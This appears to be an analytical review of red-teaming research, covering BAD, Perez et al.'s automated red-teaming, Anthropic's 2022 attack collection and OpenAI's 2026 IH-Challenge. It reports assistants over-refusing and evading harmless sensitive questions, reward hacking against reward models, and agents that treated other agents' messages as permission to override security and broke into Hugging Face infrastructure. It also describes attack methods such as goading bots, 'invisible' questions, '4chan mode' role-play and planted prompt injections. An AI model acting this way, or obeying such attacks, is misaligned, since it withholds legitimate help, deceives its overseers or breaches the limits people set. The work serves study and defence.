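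Ordinary offensive messages are a better test of whether the benefit carried over. Two rounds of training on attacks raised the score on this test from 68.1 to 85.3, almost level with the 85.8 from training on ordinary messages. The third round lowered it to 83.7 because the classifier now flagged too many safe messages. The published rates imply that it caught 275 of the 300 offensive messages, compared with 256 for the classifier trained on ordinary messages, but wrongly flagged about 82 of the 2,700 safe ones, compared with about 26. Training on attacks therefore helped against other kinds of offensive language, more than the question-answering experiments would suggest, but it also caused a growing number of false alarms.

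The way the researchers assembled the data may have inflated the scores of both retrained classifiers. All the new offensive messages came from people trying to be offensive, while all the new safe ones came from strangers making small talk, so a classifier can do fairly well just by recognising small talk. The reported label checks were also uneven. Two other workers reviewed each safe message, but Dinan and colleagues describe no similar check for the offensive ones, reporting only that they were clearly offensive.

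In a final collection of another 3,000 messages, workers saw part of a conversation and wrote an offensive next line. After one speaker mentioned a love of reading, a worker answered, "reading the menu doesnt count", which is not offensive by itself. The average score rose to 2.89 points, even though the classifier had been retrained after each of the three rounds of single-message attacks. (With two tries per point, that score implies that about a third of messages got through, while the paper's own breakdown gives 77%. Both are well above the 18% of round three.) Retraining with the conversation included brought F1 on these messages to 66.4, compared with 59.0 without it.

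### From a wrong label to a bad reply

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, made the chatbot itself the target, using a method they called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD). A worker and a bot took turns for 14 messages, and the worker tried to chat naturally while goading the bot into saying something unsafe. After each bot reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, guessed how much of the population would object, from almost nobody to more than half.

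The workers chatted with ten bots. Most were versions of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters that was trained on Reddit threads and then on crowdsourced conversations. The others included DialoGPT, a similar system, and a smaller bot set to a hostile style. The workers produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. In 79% of the conversations, the bot gave at least one offensive reply. Plain BlenderBot was offensive in 29% of its turns, DialoGPT in 47% and the hostile bot in 90%. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking the bots by these figures, because the workers became more skilled over the months of collection.

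In the 2019 project, workers wrote offensive text that the classifier failed to flag. In BAD, only the chatbot's reply counts, whether the worker's message is offensive or innocent. One worker told a bot about going to the park to see whether there was anything to steal. BlenderBot replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun", and asked about pets. The reply is harmless by itself, but here it expresses approval of stealing, which a filter that looks at one sentence at a time would miss.

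This let the researchers keep data from failed attacks. In 2019, an attack that the classifier caught did not become a training example, whereas in BAD it produces a reply labeled "safe", from the same kind of conversation as the unsafe replies. A classifier trained on this data therefore can't rely on small talk as a sign that a reply is safe. Keeping these replies is consistent with the later finding that failed attacks are useful training data, though nobody tested their value here by training without them.

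Workers often began by swearing at the bot. This worked quite well, since bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and only 12.9% of safe ones. But existing classifiers already caught obvious abuse, so these conversations added little. Xu and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions to suggest asking open questions about sensitive topics. Workers then wrote less offensive messages but got more offensive replies.

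By the workers' own ratings, the new instructions doubled the odds of an unsafe reply, but by the ratings of other people who checked the conversations afterwards, the odds rose by only about 20%. Xu and colleagues do not discuss the difference. A likely explanation is that open questions produce more borderline replies, and people trying to provoke a bad reply are more likely to judge those replies unsafe. If so, attackers who grade their own results would overstate how much their methods have improved.

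At least three other workers judged, without a firm standard, whether each message was offensive and, if so, in what way. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.53 on whether a message was offensive and 0.41 on the type of offence. Other studies of offensive language have found similar levels. All the annotators were English speakers in the United States, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that labels based on agreement may miss what offends a minority.

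The odds of an offensive reply also rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, which compounds to roughly a fivefold increase between the bot's first reply and its last. Xu and colleagues think workers were learning the particular bot's weak points, and they recommend conversations long enough for this to happen. Workers also improved from one conversation to the next. Those who returned for more conversations had been better at provoking the bot from the start, which made collection more efficient but probably narrowed the range of attackers in the dataset.

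### Defending the chatbot, and what the test measured

The main defence was a new classifier, trained on BAD and the older data, that checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it found a problem in either, the bot changed the subject by suggesting a topic such as Gary Numan or Cheetos. A second defence needed no classifier once the bot was in use. The researchers used classifiers not trained on BAD to find offensive exchanges in BlenderBot's training conversations, replaced the responses with changes of subject, and trained the bot on the result. This defence therefore does not test the new data.

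To measure safety, they gave each system 180 conversations from BAD kept out of training, and three people judged its next reply. To measure engagingness, people read two ordinary, friendly conversations, one with plain BlenderBot and one with a defended version, and said which bot they would rather talk to at length. The last column gives the share of replies that changed the subject in friendly conversations.

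| System | Acceptable replies under attack | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject in friendly chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
| With the 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| With a newer classifier, same 2019 data | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With the classifier trained on BAD | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
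| Trained to change the subject | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |

The BAD classifier left ten bad replies in 180, compared with 81 for plain BlenderBot. Most of that improvement did not require the new data. The 2019 classifier removed more than half of the bad replies, and another model trained on the same examples removed 16 more, probably because it had first been trained on Reddit conversations. The BAD classifier removed a further 13.

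The 2019 data transferred only partly to the new problem. A classifier trained on it scored an F1 of 85.9 on the 2019 attacks but 60.7 on messages from BAD. Adding BAD to the training data raised the score on BAD to 80.8 and lowered the score on the 2019 attacks to 83.9. When the researchers cut the BAD examples down to single messages, the classifier still scored 78.3 on BAD, so they concluded that the adversarial writing mattered more than the conversational context. But BAD also includes messages written by bots, unlike the older data, and its training examples come from the same source as the test messages. Separating these effects would require a set of ordinary conversations between people and bots, labelled in the same way.

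None of the preferences in the table differs reliably from an even split, so the defences do not seem to have made the bots duller. This evidence is limited, because people judged friendly conversations, in which the bot with the BAD classifier changed the subject about once in 300 replies. The comparison does not show how a user with a serious question about religion or illness would feel if the bot suggested talking about Cheetos instead. The safety test does not penalise changing the subject, so a bot that did so every time would get a perfect score. Xu and colleagues ran both tests for this reason. The preferences can also be noisy. With only the filter for sensitive topics, BlenderBot was significantly less popular, at 37%, but with an ordinary safety classifier added it scored 50%, even though it changed the subject the same number of times. The researchers say they do not know why.

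A greater weakness is that nobody attacked the finished system. The 180 conversations came from attacks on six other versions of BlenderBot, 30 from each. Using fixed conversations makes the comparison fair because every system faces the same attacks. But a worker who could see the BAD classifier at work might have found its gaps within a few turns, as workers had with its predecessors. Some gaps were easy to find. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, the defended bot said it lived in the United States and hated it there. The 2019 project repeated the cycle of attack and retraining three times, and its best evidence was that workers' scores fell. The 2020 project went through the cycle once, so it offers no evidence on whether many rounds would help.

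*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), the conference version of Xu and colleagues' paper, adds a second set of 180 test cases taken from offensive Wikipedia comments, because a bot that repeats whatever the user says might do well against subtle questions but still fail against plain swearing.

### Handing the attack to a language model

The researchers publicly released the conversations, the fixed test sets and the trained classifier on the project page for *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used the conversations to automate the attack. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and the attacker was Gopher with a different prompt. The attacker wrote a question, the chatbot answered, and a classifier trained on BAD labeled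 the answer as offensive or not.

The first attacks used no human examples. Gopher generated half a million different questions from a prompt that consisted of the heading "List of questions to ask someone" followed by the number 1. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%). Perez and colleagues then used the questions that had drawn flagged answers to get harder ones, by putting some of them in the prompt, by training the attacker on them, or by reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward. A penalty kept the attacker's questions from becoming too unlike ordinary ones. In the table, repetition is a score from 0 to 100 for how much wording each question shares with others in the set.

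| Source of the questions | Answers flagged as offensive | Questions flagged as offensive | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Successful questions in the prompt | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Training on successful questions | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
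| People, from BAD | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot gave bad answers when asked what it would do if it were invisible, so the attacker kept generating questions of that kind.

With the strongest penalty, the machine's questions were about as effective and as varied as the human ones, but the comparison put the people at a disadvantage. They had written their questions for other bots, and their success rose over many turns, whereas this test gave them one. Perez and colleagues describe the human set as 2,598 questions that open a conversation, but that is exactly the number of messages of all kinds in BAD's test portion, so the set may include other messages too.

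The clearest gains were in the number of tests and the range of failures they found. Of the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive answer, 37 did not occur in BAD, although some of these may be peculiar to Gopher. The researchers could also target other harms by rewriting one line of the attacker's prompt. When they prompted the attacker for questions about phone numbers, the chatbot gave a phone number in 3,206 of 100,000 answers, and some were the real numbers of hospitals and private individuals. A simple text search can find phone numbers, so nobody had to judge each answer.

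For whole conversations, one version of the attacker imitated examples from the 85 conversations in BAD with at least seven offensive replies. The share of offensive answers tended to rise as these machine-led conversations went on, and one offensive answer made the next more likely. This suggests that workers learning a bot's weaknesses does not fully explain the similar rise in BAD, part of which may have come from bots continuing in the tone already set.

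BAD also gave the new classifier a shortcut. Because the worker always spoke first, messages in odd-numbered positions were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, and the classifier learned to use position as a clue. Perez and colleagues noticed this when it flagged far too many of the attacker's opening questions. They fixed the problem by adding a "Hello" message before each question, which moved the question to an even-numbered position. As with "not" in natural language inference, the clue came from how the researchers had set up the task.

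People still had to decide which harms to look for, write the prompts and read the results. The 18,444 failures are answers flagged by a classifier that correctly labeled 84.5% of messages in BAD. When so few answers are offensive, false alarms can make up much of the total even if their rate is modest. Perez and colleagues recommend that people or other classifiers check flagged answers if false alarms are common. Missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody reads the answers that the classifier passes, and a classifier for offensive language will not detect misinformation. The researchers suggest removing certain jokes from the training data and blocking certain phrases, but they did not retrain the chatbot and attack it again. Anthropic still used human attackers, hiring crowd workers for a much larger collection published later in 2022.

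## Anthropic's 2022 collection of 38,961 red-team attacks

Between November 2021 and June 2022, crowd workers made 38,961 attempts to get AI assistants built by Anthropic to say harmful things. Ganguli and colleagues, who ran the project, name Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) as one of the two earlier efforts most similar to theirs. They also credit tests of classifiers as inspiration, including work in which people repeatedly built, broke and fixed a model. The Anthropic collection has nearly seven times as many conversations as BAD, and its largest assistants had 52 billion parameters, compared with 2.7 billion for BlenderBot.

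Two changes in method matter more than the collection's size. In BAD, workers labelled single replies as safe or unsafe, and the labels trained a classifier. Anthropic's workers chose between pairs of replies, and their choices trained a reward model. They also attacked the defended assistants live, which nobody had done with the finished BlenderBot.

### From an attack to a reward

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who asks an assistant for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Suppose one of the crowd workers planned this attack. The worker first writes a short description of the plan and then sends the request. The assistant offers two replies. One names an app that will do this, and the other says that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy. The worker picks the more harmful reply, and the conversation continues from there, usually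 for no more than four turns. At the end, the worker rates the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

Workers were asked to be creative, keep to one topic and avoid obvious profanity. Each conversation was with a randomly chosen version of the assistant, and workers did not know which one they were attacking.

Showing two replies gives the attacker twice as many chances to get a bad one. It also makes every turn a preference pair. Since the worker picked the reply about the app, the warning about privacy counts as the less harmful reply, and training raises its score relative to the other. Failed attacks can also contribute, because two mild replies still make a pair if the worker clearly thinks one is worse. Anthropic dropped only the comparisons where the worker expressed the weakest available preference. The question-answering experiments had already suggested that failed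 attempts are worth keeping.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a companion paper from April 2022, describes what happened to the pairs. The reward model learned from them and from a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then used 137,000 prompts from the human conversations and another 369,000 that a language model had written in imitation of them. The assistant wrote one reply to each prompt, and its reward was

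reward = score − 0.001 × KL,

where KL measures how far the assistant's word probabilities have moved from those it started with. KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty cost the assistant less than 0.1 points of score, or about 17 Elo points. The researchers thought that it might be wholly unnecessary. With so small a penalty, avoiding reward hacking depended almost entirely on how accurate the reward model was.

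Anthropic repeated the cycle of collection and retraining only for helpfulness. Over about five weeks, it updated its assistants roughly weekly and gathered 22,000 new comparisons of their replies, none from red-teaming. Of the 44,000 red-team comparisons that the companion paper describes, 42,000 came from attacks on the original assistant, which had not been trained on human preferences between replies. Attackers therefore produced almost all of the red-team training data against a model that did not change.

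For helpfulness, the researchers also compared two training sets of equal size, one with data from the original assistant alone and one that included data from later rounds. Workers preferred the assistant trained on the set with later rounds. The researchers didn't run an equivalent experiment with attacks, so their results don't show whether repeated retraining would have made the assistants safer.

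### Four kinds of assistant under attack

All 324 attackers lived in the United States. They attacked four kinds of assistant, each with versions of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Assistant | Attacks | Attackers' own ratings | Reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: one sample conversation in the prompt | 5,152 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Prompted: 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 | No discernible difference from plain | Little difference from plain |
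| Best of 16: the reward model picks from 16 drafts | 3,981 | Hardest to attack | Least harmful overall, no trend with size |
| Reinforcement learning | 7,871 | No clear trend with size | Less harmful as size increases, level with best-of-16 at 52 billion |

Workers rated about 35% of all attacks as successful. This overall rate is a poor guide to how the defended assistants did, since 46% of the attacks were on the 52-billion-parameter prompted assistant. It received so many because its conversations supplied the training pairs.

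The safety prompt's failure is the most informative result about live testing. Anthropic had earlier found the prompt's 14 sample conversations surprisingly effective at making models less toxic, especially large ones, but those tests gave every model the same fixed list of text openings to continue. Under live attack, the prompted assistant did no better than the plain one by either measure, and at 52 billion parameters the plain one scored as less harmful. Neither assistant was trained on the reward model's scores, so this comparison avoids the circularity that affects the reinforcement-learning results.

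Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed openings were less adversarial than a person in conversation. This is plausible, since a person can rephrase a refused request, and someone who always continues from the worse of two replies steers the conversation away from the behaviour in the sample conversations. But the two tests also covered different harms. The fixed test measured toxic text, while the attackers could also ask for advice on lying or cheating, which an assistant can give in polite language. Replaying the same recorded attacks against both assistants would have helped to separate the effect of a live attacker from that of a different kind of harm.

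Reviewers later sorted 1,000 of the attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying. Among these five, attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. The defended assistants still failed at times. In one published conversation, the assistant trained by reinforcement learning went along with a harmful request for several turns, inventing information, before it refused.

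It is hard to judge whether an attack succeeded when the model may have invented the information it gave. In 916 attacks, workers tried to extract personal details such as home addresses. Some of the addresses they got did not exist, and the researchers had no easy way to check details such as social security numbers. They also could not be sure that workers who asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine knew enough to judge the answer. A rating of 4 therefore shows that the reply looked harmful to the worker who asked for it, but not that it would have helped anyone do harm.

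### Grading a model with the score it trained on

In a policy memo on the project, Anthropic (2022) recommends red-teaming both for developing safer systems and for measuring how well safety techniques work. The researchers used one reward model for both purposes. They trained the reinforcement learning assistants to raise its score, then used that score as one of their two measures of safety. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such assistants should score well by design.

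The problem matters because the paper's main finding depends on which measure is used. By the reward model's scores, assistants trained by reinforcement learning clearly become harder to attack as they get larger, but the attackers' ratings show no clear trend with size for any kind of assistant.

The higher scores of the larger assistants still suggest that what those assistants learned in training carried over to live attack. Reinforcement learning used a fixed set of prompts, whereas the attackers wrote new messages and adapted them to the replies, so the assistants could have learned to score well on the training prompts and still done poorly against a determined person. But the scores show only that the larger assistants were better at producing replies the reward model rates as harmless. The attackers' ratings are the only direct evidence across all three sizes of whether people would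 agree.

Individual ratings are noisy, but that noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement. There were more than 2,200 attacks on each size of the reinforcement-learning assistant. On a scale from 0 to 4, the random error in an average of that many independent ratings is at most about 0.04 points. The true error is larger because a few workers supplied most of the ratings, but it is unlikely to hide a big difference. A systematic shift in the ratings could still hide one. For example, workers might have given higher ratings to harmful advice when a larger model wrote it more fluently.

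Reward hacking is another possible explanation, since a larger assistant may be better at finding replies that the reward model overrates. The trend could also arise because each assistant trained with a reward model of its own size. If the 52-billion-parameter reward model then produced all the scores, which would be the natural choice although the paper does not specify it, only the largest assistant was scored by the same model it had trained with. That difference alone could create a trend with size. The companion paper reports a related effect, in which assistants trained against smaller reward models eventually did poorly when the 52-billion-parameter one scored them.

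The best-of-16 assistants also used reward models of matching size, yet their scores show no trend. This is some evidence against the matching explanation, but it is not decisive, because picking the best two of sixteen drafts is much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning can be. Its KL divergence is about 2, by an approximation that Anthropic uses, while reinforcement learning can reach far higher values.

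The evidence for best-of-16 is also stronger because the attackers, who never saw its scores, found these assistants the hardest to provoke. The scores alone would be just as circular. For reinforcement learning, the best independent support comes from the companion paper, in which workers compared assistants side by side and found those trained on both kinds of comparison much less harmful than those trained only to be helpful. The training therefore seems to have reduced what workers regard as harm, even if the benefit of size is doubtful.

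Anthropic had also tried a less circular way of scoring. The researchers split the comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, used one for reinforcement learning and scored the assistant with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the held-back one, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. A held-back reward model would have been a better way to score the red-team conversations, though not a fully independent one, because the same workers had labelled both halves and both models could share any systematic error in those labels.

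Three people other than the attacker reviewed 500 conversations with each of two 52-billion-parameter assistants, one prompted and one trained by reinforcement learning. The review covered only the largest size, so it can't show whether size helps. Reviewing conversations with the smaller assistants too would have been the most direct way to find out.

### Who wrote the attacks

About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. They averaged more than 600 attacks each, while the other workers averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also much better than others at provoking the assistants, so one kind of assistant might have looked safer only because weaker attackers tested it.

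Ganguli and colleagues checked for this with a statistical model that gives each worker a separate baseline and estimates the difference between assistants. It also adjusts for the worker's recruitment platform and for how harmful the attack plan was, as scored by the reward model. The main results held. This is good evidence that a few prolific or skilled workers did not cause the differences between assistants. But the adjustment can't account for attacks nobody wrote, and the reward model still learned what counts as harmful mainly from a small group.

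Most of Anthropic's attackers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, whether or not the attacks succeeded, so they had a reason to work fast and repeat themselves. Some used templates such as "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y" and changed only X and Y, which raised the number of attacks without adding much variety. The researchers had the impression that the attacks they collected were more diverse than those in BAD, but they did not measure this.

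Anthropic's staff found some gaps in the dataset by attacking the models informally. When they asked the assistant to play a malevolent character, for example by telling it to enter "4chan mode", it produced the kind of offensive text found on that internet forum. The released data contains no such attacks. It also contains no requests for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. The researchers had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity, and they acknowledge that mentioning code or recruiting experts might have produced these attacks.

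The low agreement on attack success concerns the ratings given at the end of each conversation. These ratings did not train the reward model, which learned from the choices between replies. Comparing only the three reviewers, without the attacker, raised Fleiss's kappa for success or failure from 0.49 to as much as 0.55. This suggests that the attackers' ratings differed slightly from everyone else's, as they had in BAD.

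In the companion paper, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 choices, which covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this is equivalent to a kappa of roughly 0.26. The researchers suspected that the sample was harder than average, but they had also done little to improve agreement. They selected their regular workers for the quality of their writing, because they thought people who hold interesting conversations are also better judges, and never removed anyone for disagreeing with others.

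Agreement this low harms a reward model less than one might expect, because workers' mistakes, if they are random, tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. It also gave significantly lower scores to replies that the BAD workers had marked as harmful than to the others. These replies came from different bots under attack by different people, so they tested the model out of distribution, though the test covered only the first reply in each conversation.

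Neither result shows that the attacks were necessary. Unlike the 2019 Facebook project and the randomised question-answering trial, Anthropic's work had no comparison group. Anthropic collected no harmlessness comparisons from ordinary conversations, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reward model's ability came from people trying to provoke the assistant and how much came from simply having 44,000 comparisons.

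### Refusal as a shortcut

A larger dataset averages out workers' random mistakes but not the preferences they share. If most workers consider an evasive reply less harmful than a thoughtful one, more data only trains the reward model to favor evasion more consistently. Later in 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request. They concluded that this happened because workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages.

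Refusing is the right response to a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, but it becomes a shortcut when the assistant refuses whatever looks sensitive. Earlier in the project, many assistants gave the same exaggerated response to every sensitive-looking message and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Even the final version declined to answer "Who is the most beautiful person?", saying it was an AI with no opinions on beauty.

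The companion paper's explanation is that an assistant probably needs only to recognise a red-team prompt and reply with something like "I can't answer that" to score well. Being helpful requires different knowledge for every request, so the assistant learns to refuse first during reinforcement learning. The scores fit this explanation, since the assistant's replies to red-team prompts scored near the top of the range in the human comparisons, while its replies to requests for help were still in the ordinary range.

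Another experiment in the paper suggests that red-team messages are easy to recognize. The researchers recorded the 52-billion-parameter model's internal activity on ordinary requests for help, then measured how much its activity on a new message differed. Without any red-team examples, this method ranked a random red-team message as stranger than a random request for help about 85% of the time. With ten examples, the figure rose to 94%.

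Having workers choose the more harmful reply added to this problem. Once a worker has picked the wifi app, the next two replies continue a conversation in which the assistant has already agreed to help. Later comparisons are therefore mostly between bad replies and worse ones, with few examples of an assistant explaining why it won't help and perhaps talking the person out of the idea, a skill the researchers call "hostage negotiation". They chose this design so that attackers could fully exploit a weakness once they found it, which made the collection more useful for exposing failures but less useful for teaching good behaviour.

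In early versions of the task, Anthropic asked workers to provoke harmful behaviour while also choosing the least harmful response. Workers sometimes got confused and made mistakes. The researchers still recommended that future projects collect the best possible replies to harmful requests, with clearer instructions.

Helpfulness data was the main data that balanced the red-team attacks. It came from a separate task in which workers asked the assistant for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. The researchers trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data, each with 42,000 comparisons in total. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so one trained only on red-team data systematically scored the less helpful answer to an ordinary question higher. Models trained on mixtures did well on both, and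 large ones were less sensitive to the exact proportions. The researchers suspect that the reward model first classifies the conversation and then applies the appropriate standard.

If so, a harmless question that resembles an attack could still have the wrong standard applied to it, and mixing the data would not fully solve the problem. The researchers therefore also used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which they describe as a partial solution. In the final training run, the assistant's ability to tell which of two replies was less harmful did not seem to improve, and they attribute this to the large share of these prompts.

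Evasiveness also affects the results of the live attacks. Ganguli and colleagues believe that the best-of-16 assistants may have been the hardest to provoke because they tended to avoid questions. An attacker who gets only "I can't answer that" will report failure, and the reward model will give a high score. These assistants do well on both measures, but a useless assistant would too. Xu and colleagues had measured engagingness separately for this reason.

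### Keeping the attacks and replacing the labels

Bai and colleagues kept the workers' attacks but discarded their judgements about harm. They gave the red-team prompts to an assistant that had been trained only to be helpful, and told it to criticise its answers according to a short list of written principles and then rewrite the answers. After training on the rewritten answers, the assistant produced two replies to each prompt, and a language model chose between them according to one of the principles. The reward model was trained on these choices instead of human comparisons about harm, but the comparisons about helpfulness still came from people.

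They also began telling workers to prefer the less evasive reply when two were equally harmless. This made the harmlessness gap between assistants trained on human comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness and those trained only on helpfulness comparisons smaller than it would otherwise have been. This suggests that part of the safety advantage workers had seen in the assistants trained on both came from a preference for evasive replies.

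Under the new instructions, workers preferred the assistant trained on machine choices to those trained on human judgements of harm. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the older assistants had learned from people who rewarded evasion and were then judged by workers told not to reward it. Even so, the attacks in the 2022 collection remained useful for longer than the opinions of the people who wrote them. Bai and colleagues, citing Xu and colleagues, note that evasion can be a virtue in some contexts, but they regarded it as a problem because it made the assistant less helpful and less transparent.

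Anthropic released the human comparisons publicly, and other developers continued to use them. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) calls them the most popular large open dataset of their kind. It examines whether training on them makes models refuse safe requests, and whether those refusals affect some demographic groups more than others. Its researchers knew of no earlier external audit of any preference dataset.

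## Paid attackers who adapt to the model: the 2026 IH-Challenge test

Anthropic's attackers in 2022 rated the success of their own attacks, and reviewers often disagreed with the ratings. In March 2026 OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a dataset of tasks on which a short program can check whether an attack worked. OpenAI retrained a model on these tasks, then paid 127 people to attack it and to keep revising attacks that failed.

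### Which instruction comes first

A chat model receives instructions from several sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the system message first, then the developer who built the application, then the user, then text from tools such as a web browser. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. This rule is the instruction hierarchy, the "IH" in the dataset's name. If a developer tells a maths tutor not to give away answers and a student asks for one, the tutor should offer a hint instead.

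The rule matters more once models read email and operate software. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override their security instructions.

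Each IH-Challenge task combines a simple higher-ranked rule with a lower-ranked message meant to make the model break it. The rule might be to answer only "yes" or "no", to avoid certain words or to keep a four-digit PIN secret. A Python script checks the reply, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for keeping the rule. An attacker model writes new attacks during training.

The rules are simple so that a failure means the model obeyed the wrong instruction rather than misunderstood a hard one. The script avoids the mistakes that language models make as judges. In one of the researchers' examples, the system message allowed only the labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral", and the attacker asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the language model judging the attack declared it a success.

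A model could still score well by refusing everything, a shortcut that had been a problem with Anthropic's assistants. IH-Challenge therefore includes harmless requests that look like violations, such as a request for a dummy PIN to use in testing. Leaving these out raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score for answering harmless requests from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness in safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%.

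### A shared bounty and three targets

The 127 attackers were remote workers across the United States. Their education ranged from high school to a PhD, and about half had a bachelor's degree. They attacked three systems: GPT-5-Mini, the retrained version (GPT-5-Mini-R), and the retrained version with an output monitor. There were 19 task types, and so 57 combinations of system and task type. Each worker was to attack ten combinations, each with a different task type.

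On top of base pay, the researchers offered a bounty for each combination, split among the attackers who broke it. The bounty was $30 for every attacker assigned to the combination. Most combinations had 17, so a single winner would usually get $510, falling to $30 each if everyone succeeded. This rewards effort on hard combinations and discourages attackers from telling each other what works. The researchers wanted to prevent sharing because it would make individual attackers look more capable than they were. Anthropic, by contrast, had paid most of its attackers the same whether or not they succeeded. Attackers in this test earned nothing for finding a second way to break the same combination, so the results give little idea of how many ways there are.

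The last column below divides the share of tasks broken by the average number of attempts.

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Published success rate per attempt | Tasks broken ÷ attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% | 1.10% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.22% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.16% |

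These percentages correspond to 98, 31 and 19 broken tasks. The difference between the first two is far too large to be chance, even though workers made about 60% more attempts against the retrained model. Ten assignments for each of 127 workers would make 1,270, but the results cover only 804 tasks. The three systems have almost equal task counts, so the missing assignments probably did not favour one of them. But if workers tended to skip the hardest tasks, all three success rates are too high.

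The researchers give no formula for the per-attempt rate, and it doesn't equal the share of tasks broken divided by the average number of attempts. Likely explanations are that some workers broke the same task more than once and the researchers counted every success, or that the researchers calculated a rate for each task and averaged those, which gives more weight to tasks broken in few attempts. Retraining cut the published rate to about a quarter of its original level, while the rate calculated by division fell to about a fifth.

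Per-attempt rates also depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The attackers planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as emails, web pages and code. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. But they could see the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict, and they asked for one on only 67,634 attempts. Counting only those, the success rate would be 12.8%.

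The per-task rate is usually more useful to defenders, because a real attacker can keep trying. If every attempt on GPT-5-Mini-R had an independent 0.22% chance of success, someone with 500 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of breaking a task. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some tasks may resist every attack a given person can think of. However, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the attackers as a group showed no sign of running out of ideas.

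The output monitor is the same model used a second time. It reads the conversation and the reply, and if it detects a violation, the attack counts as a failure. Workers broke 31 tasks without the monitor and 19 with it, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if the monitor had no effect, and workers also made fewer attempts against it. The human test doesn't measure how often the monitor would block harmless replies.

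### Why old attacks give too good a score

OpenAI also tested both models on a fixed set of conversations from human red-teaming of its previous models. The share of conversations handled correctly rose from 84% to 95% for conflicts between user and system instructions, and from 83% to 95% for conflicts between user and developer instructions. It stayed at 86% for conflicts between developer and system instructions.

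Apart from the developer-system conflicts, the old conversations and the live test show a similar relative improvement. Failures fell by about 70% in the first two groups of old conversations, and the share of tasks broken by live attackers fell by 68%. But the retrained model looks less safe in the live test, where attackers broke 11.7% of their tasks, than in the old user-system conversations, where it failed 5% of the time. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different. One clear reason for the gap is that an old conversation gives the attacker one chance, whereas a live attacker had about 50 and could learn from each failure.

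Old attacks also target the weaknesses of older models, just as the first *Adversarial NLI* test set targeted BERT's. A new model may resist them because developers have fixed those weaknesses, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks that nobody has tried yet. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer adaptive attacks have broken defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

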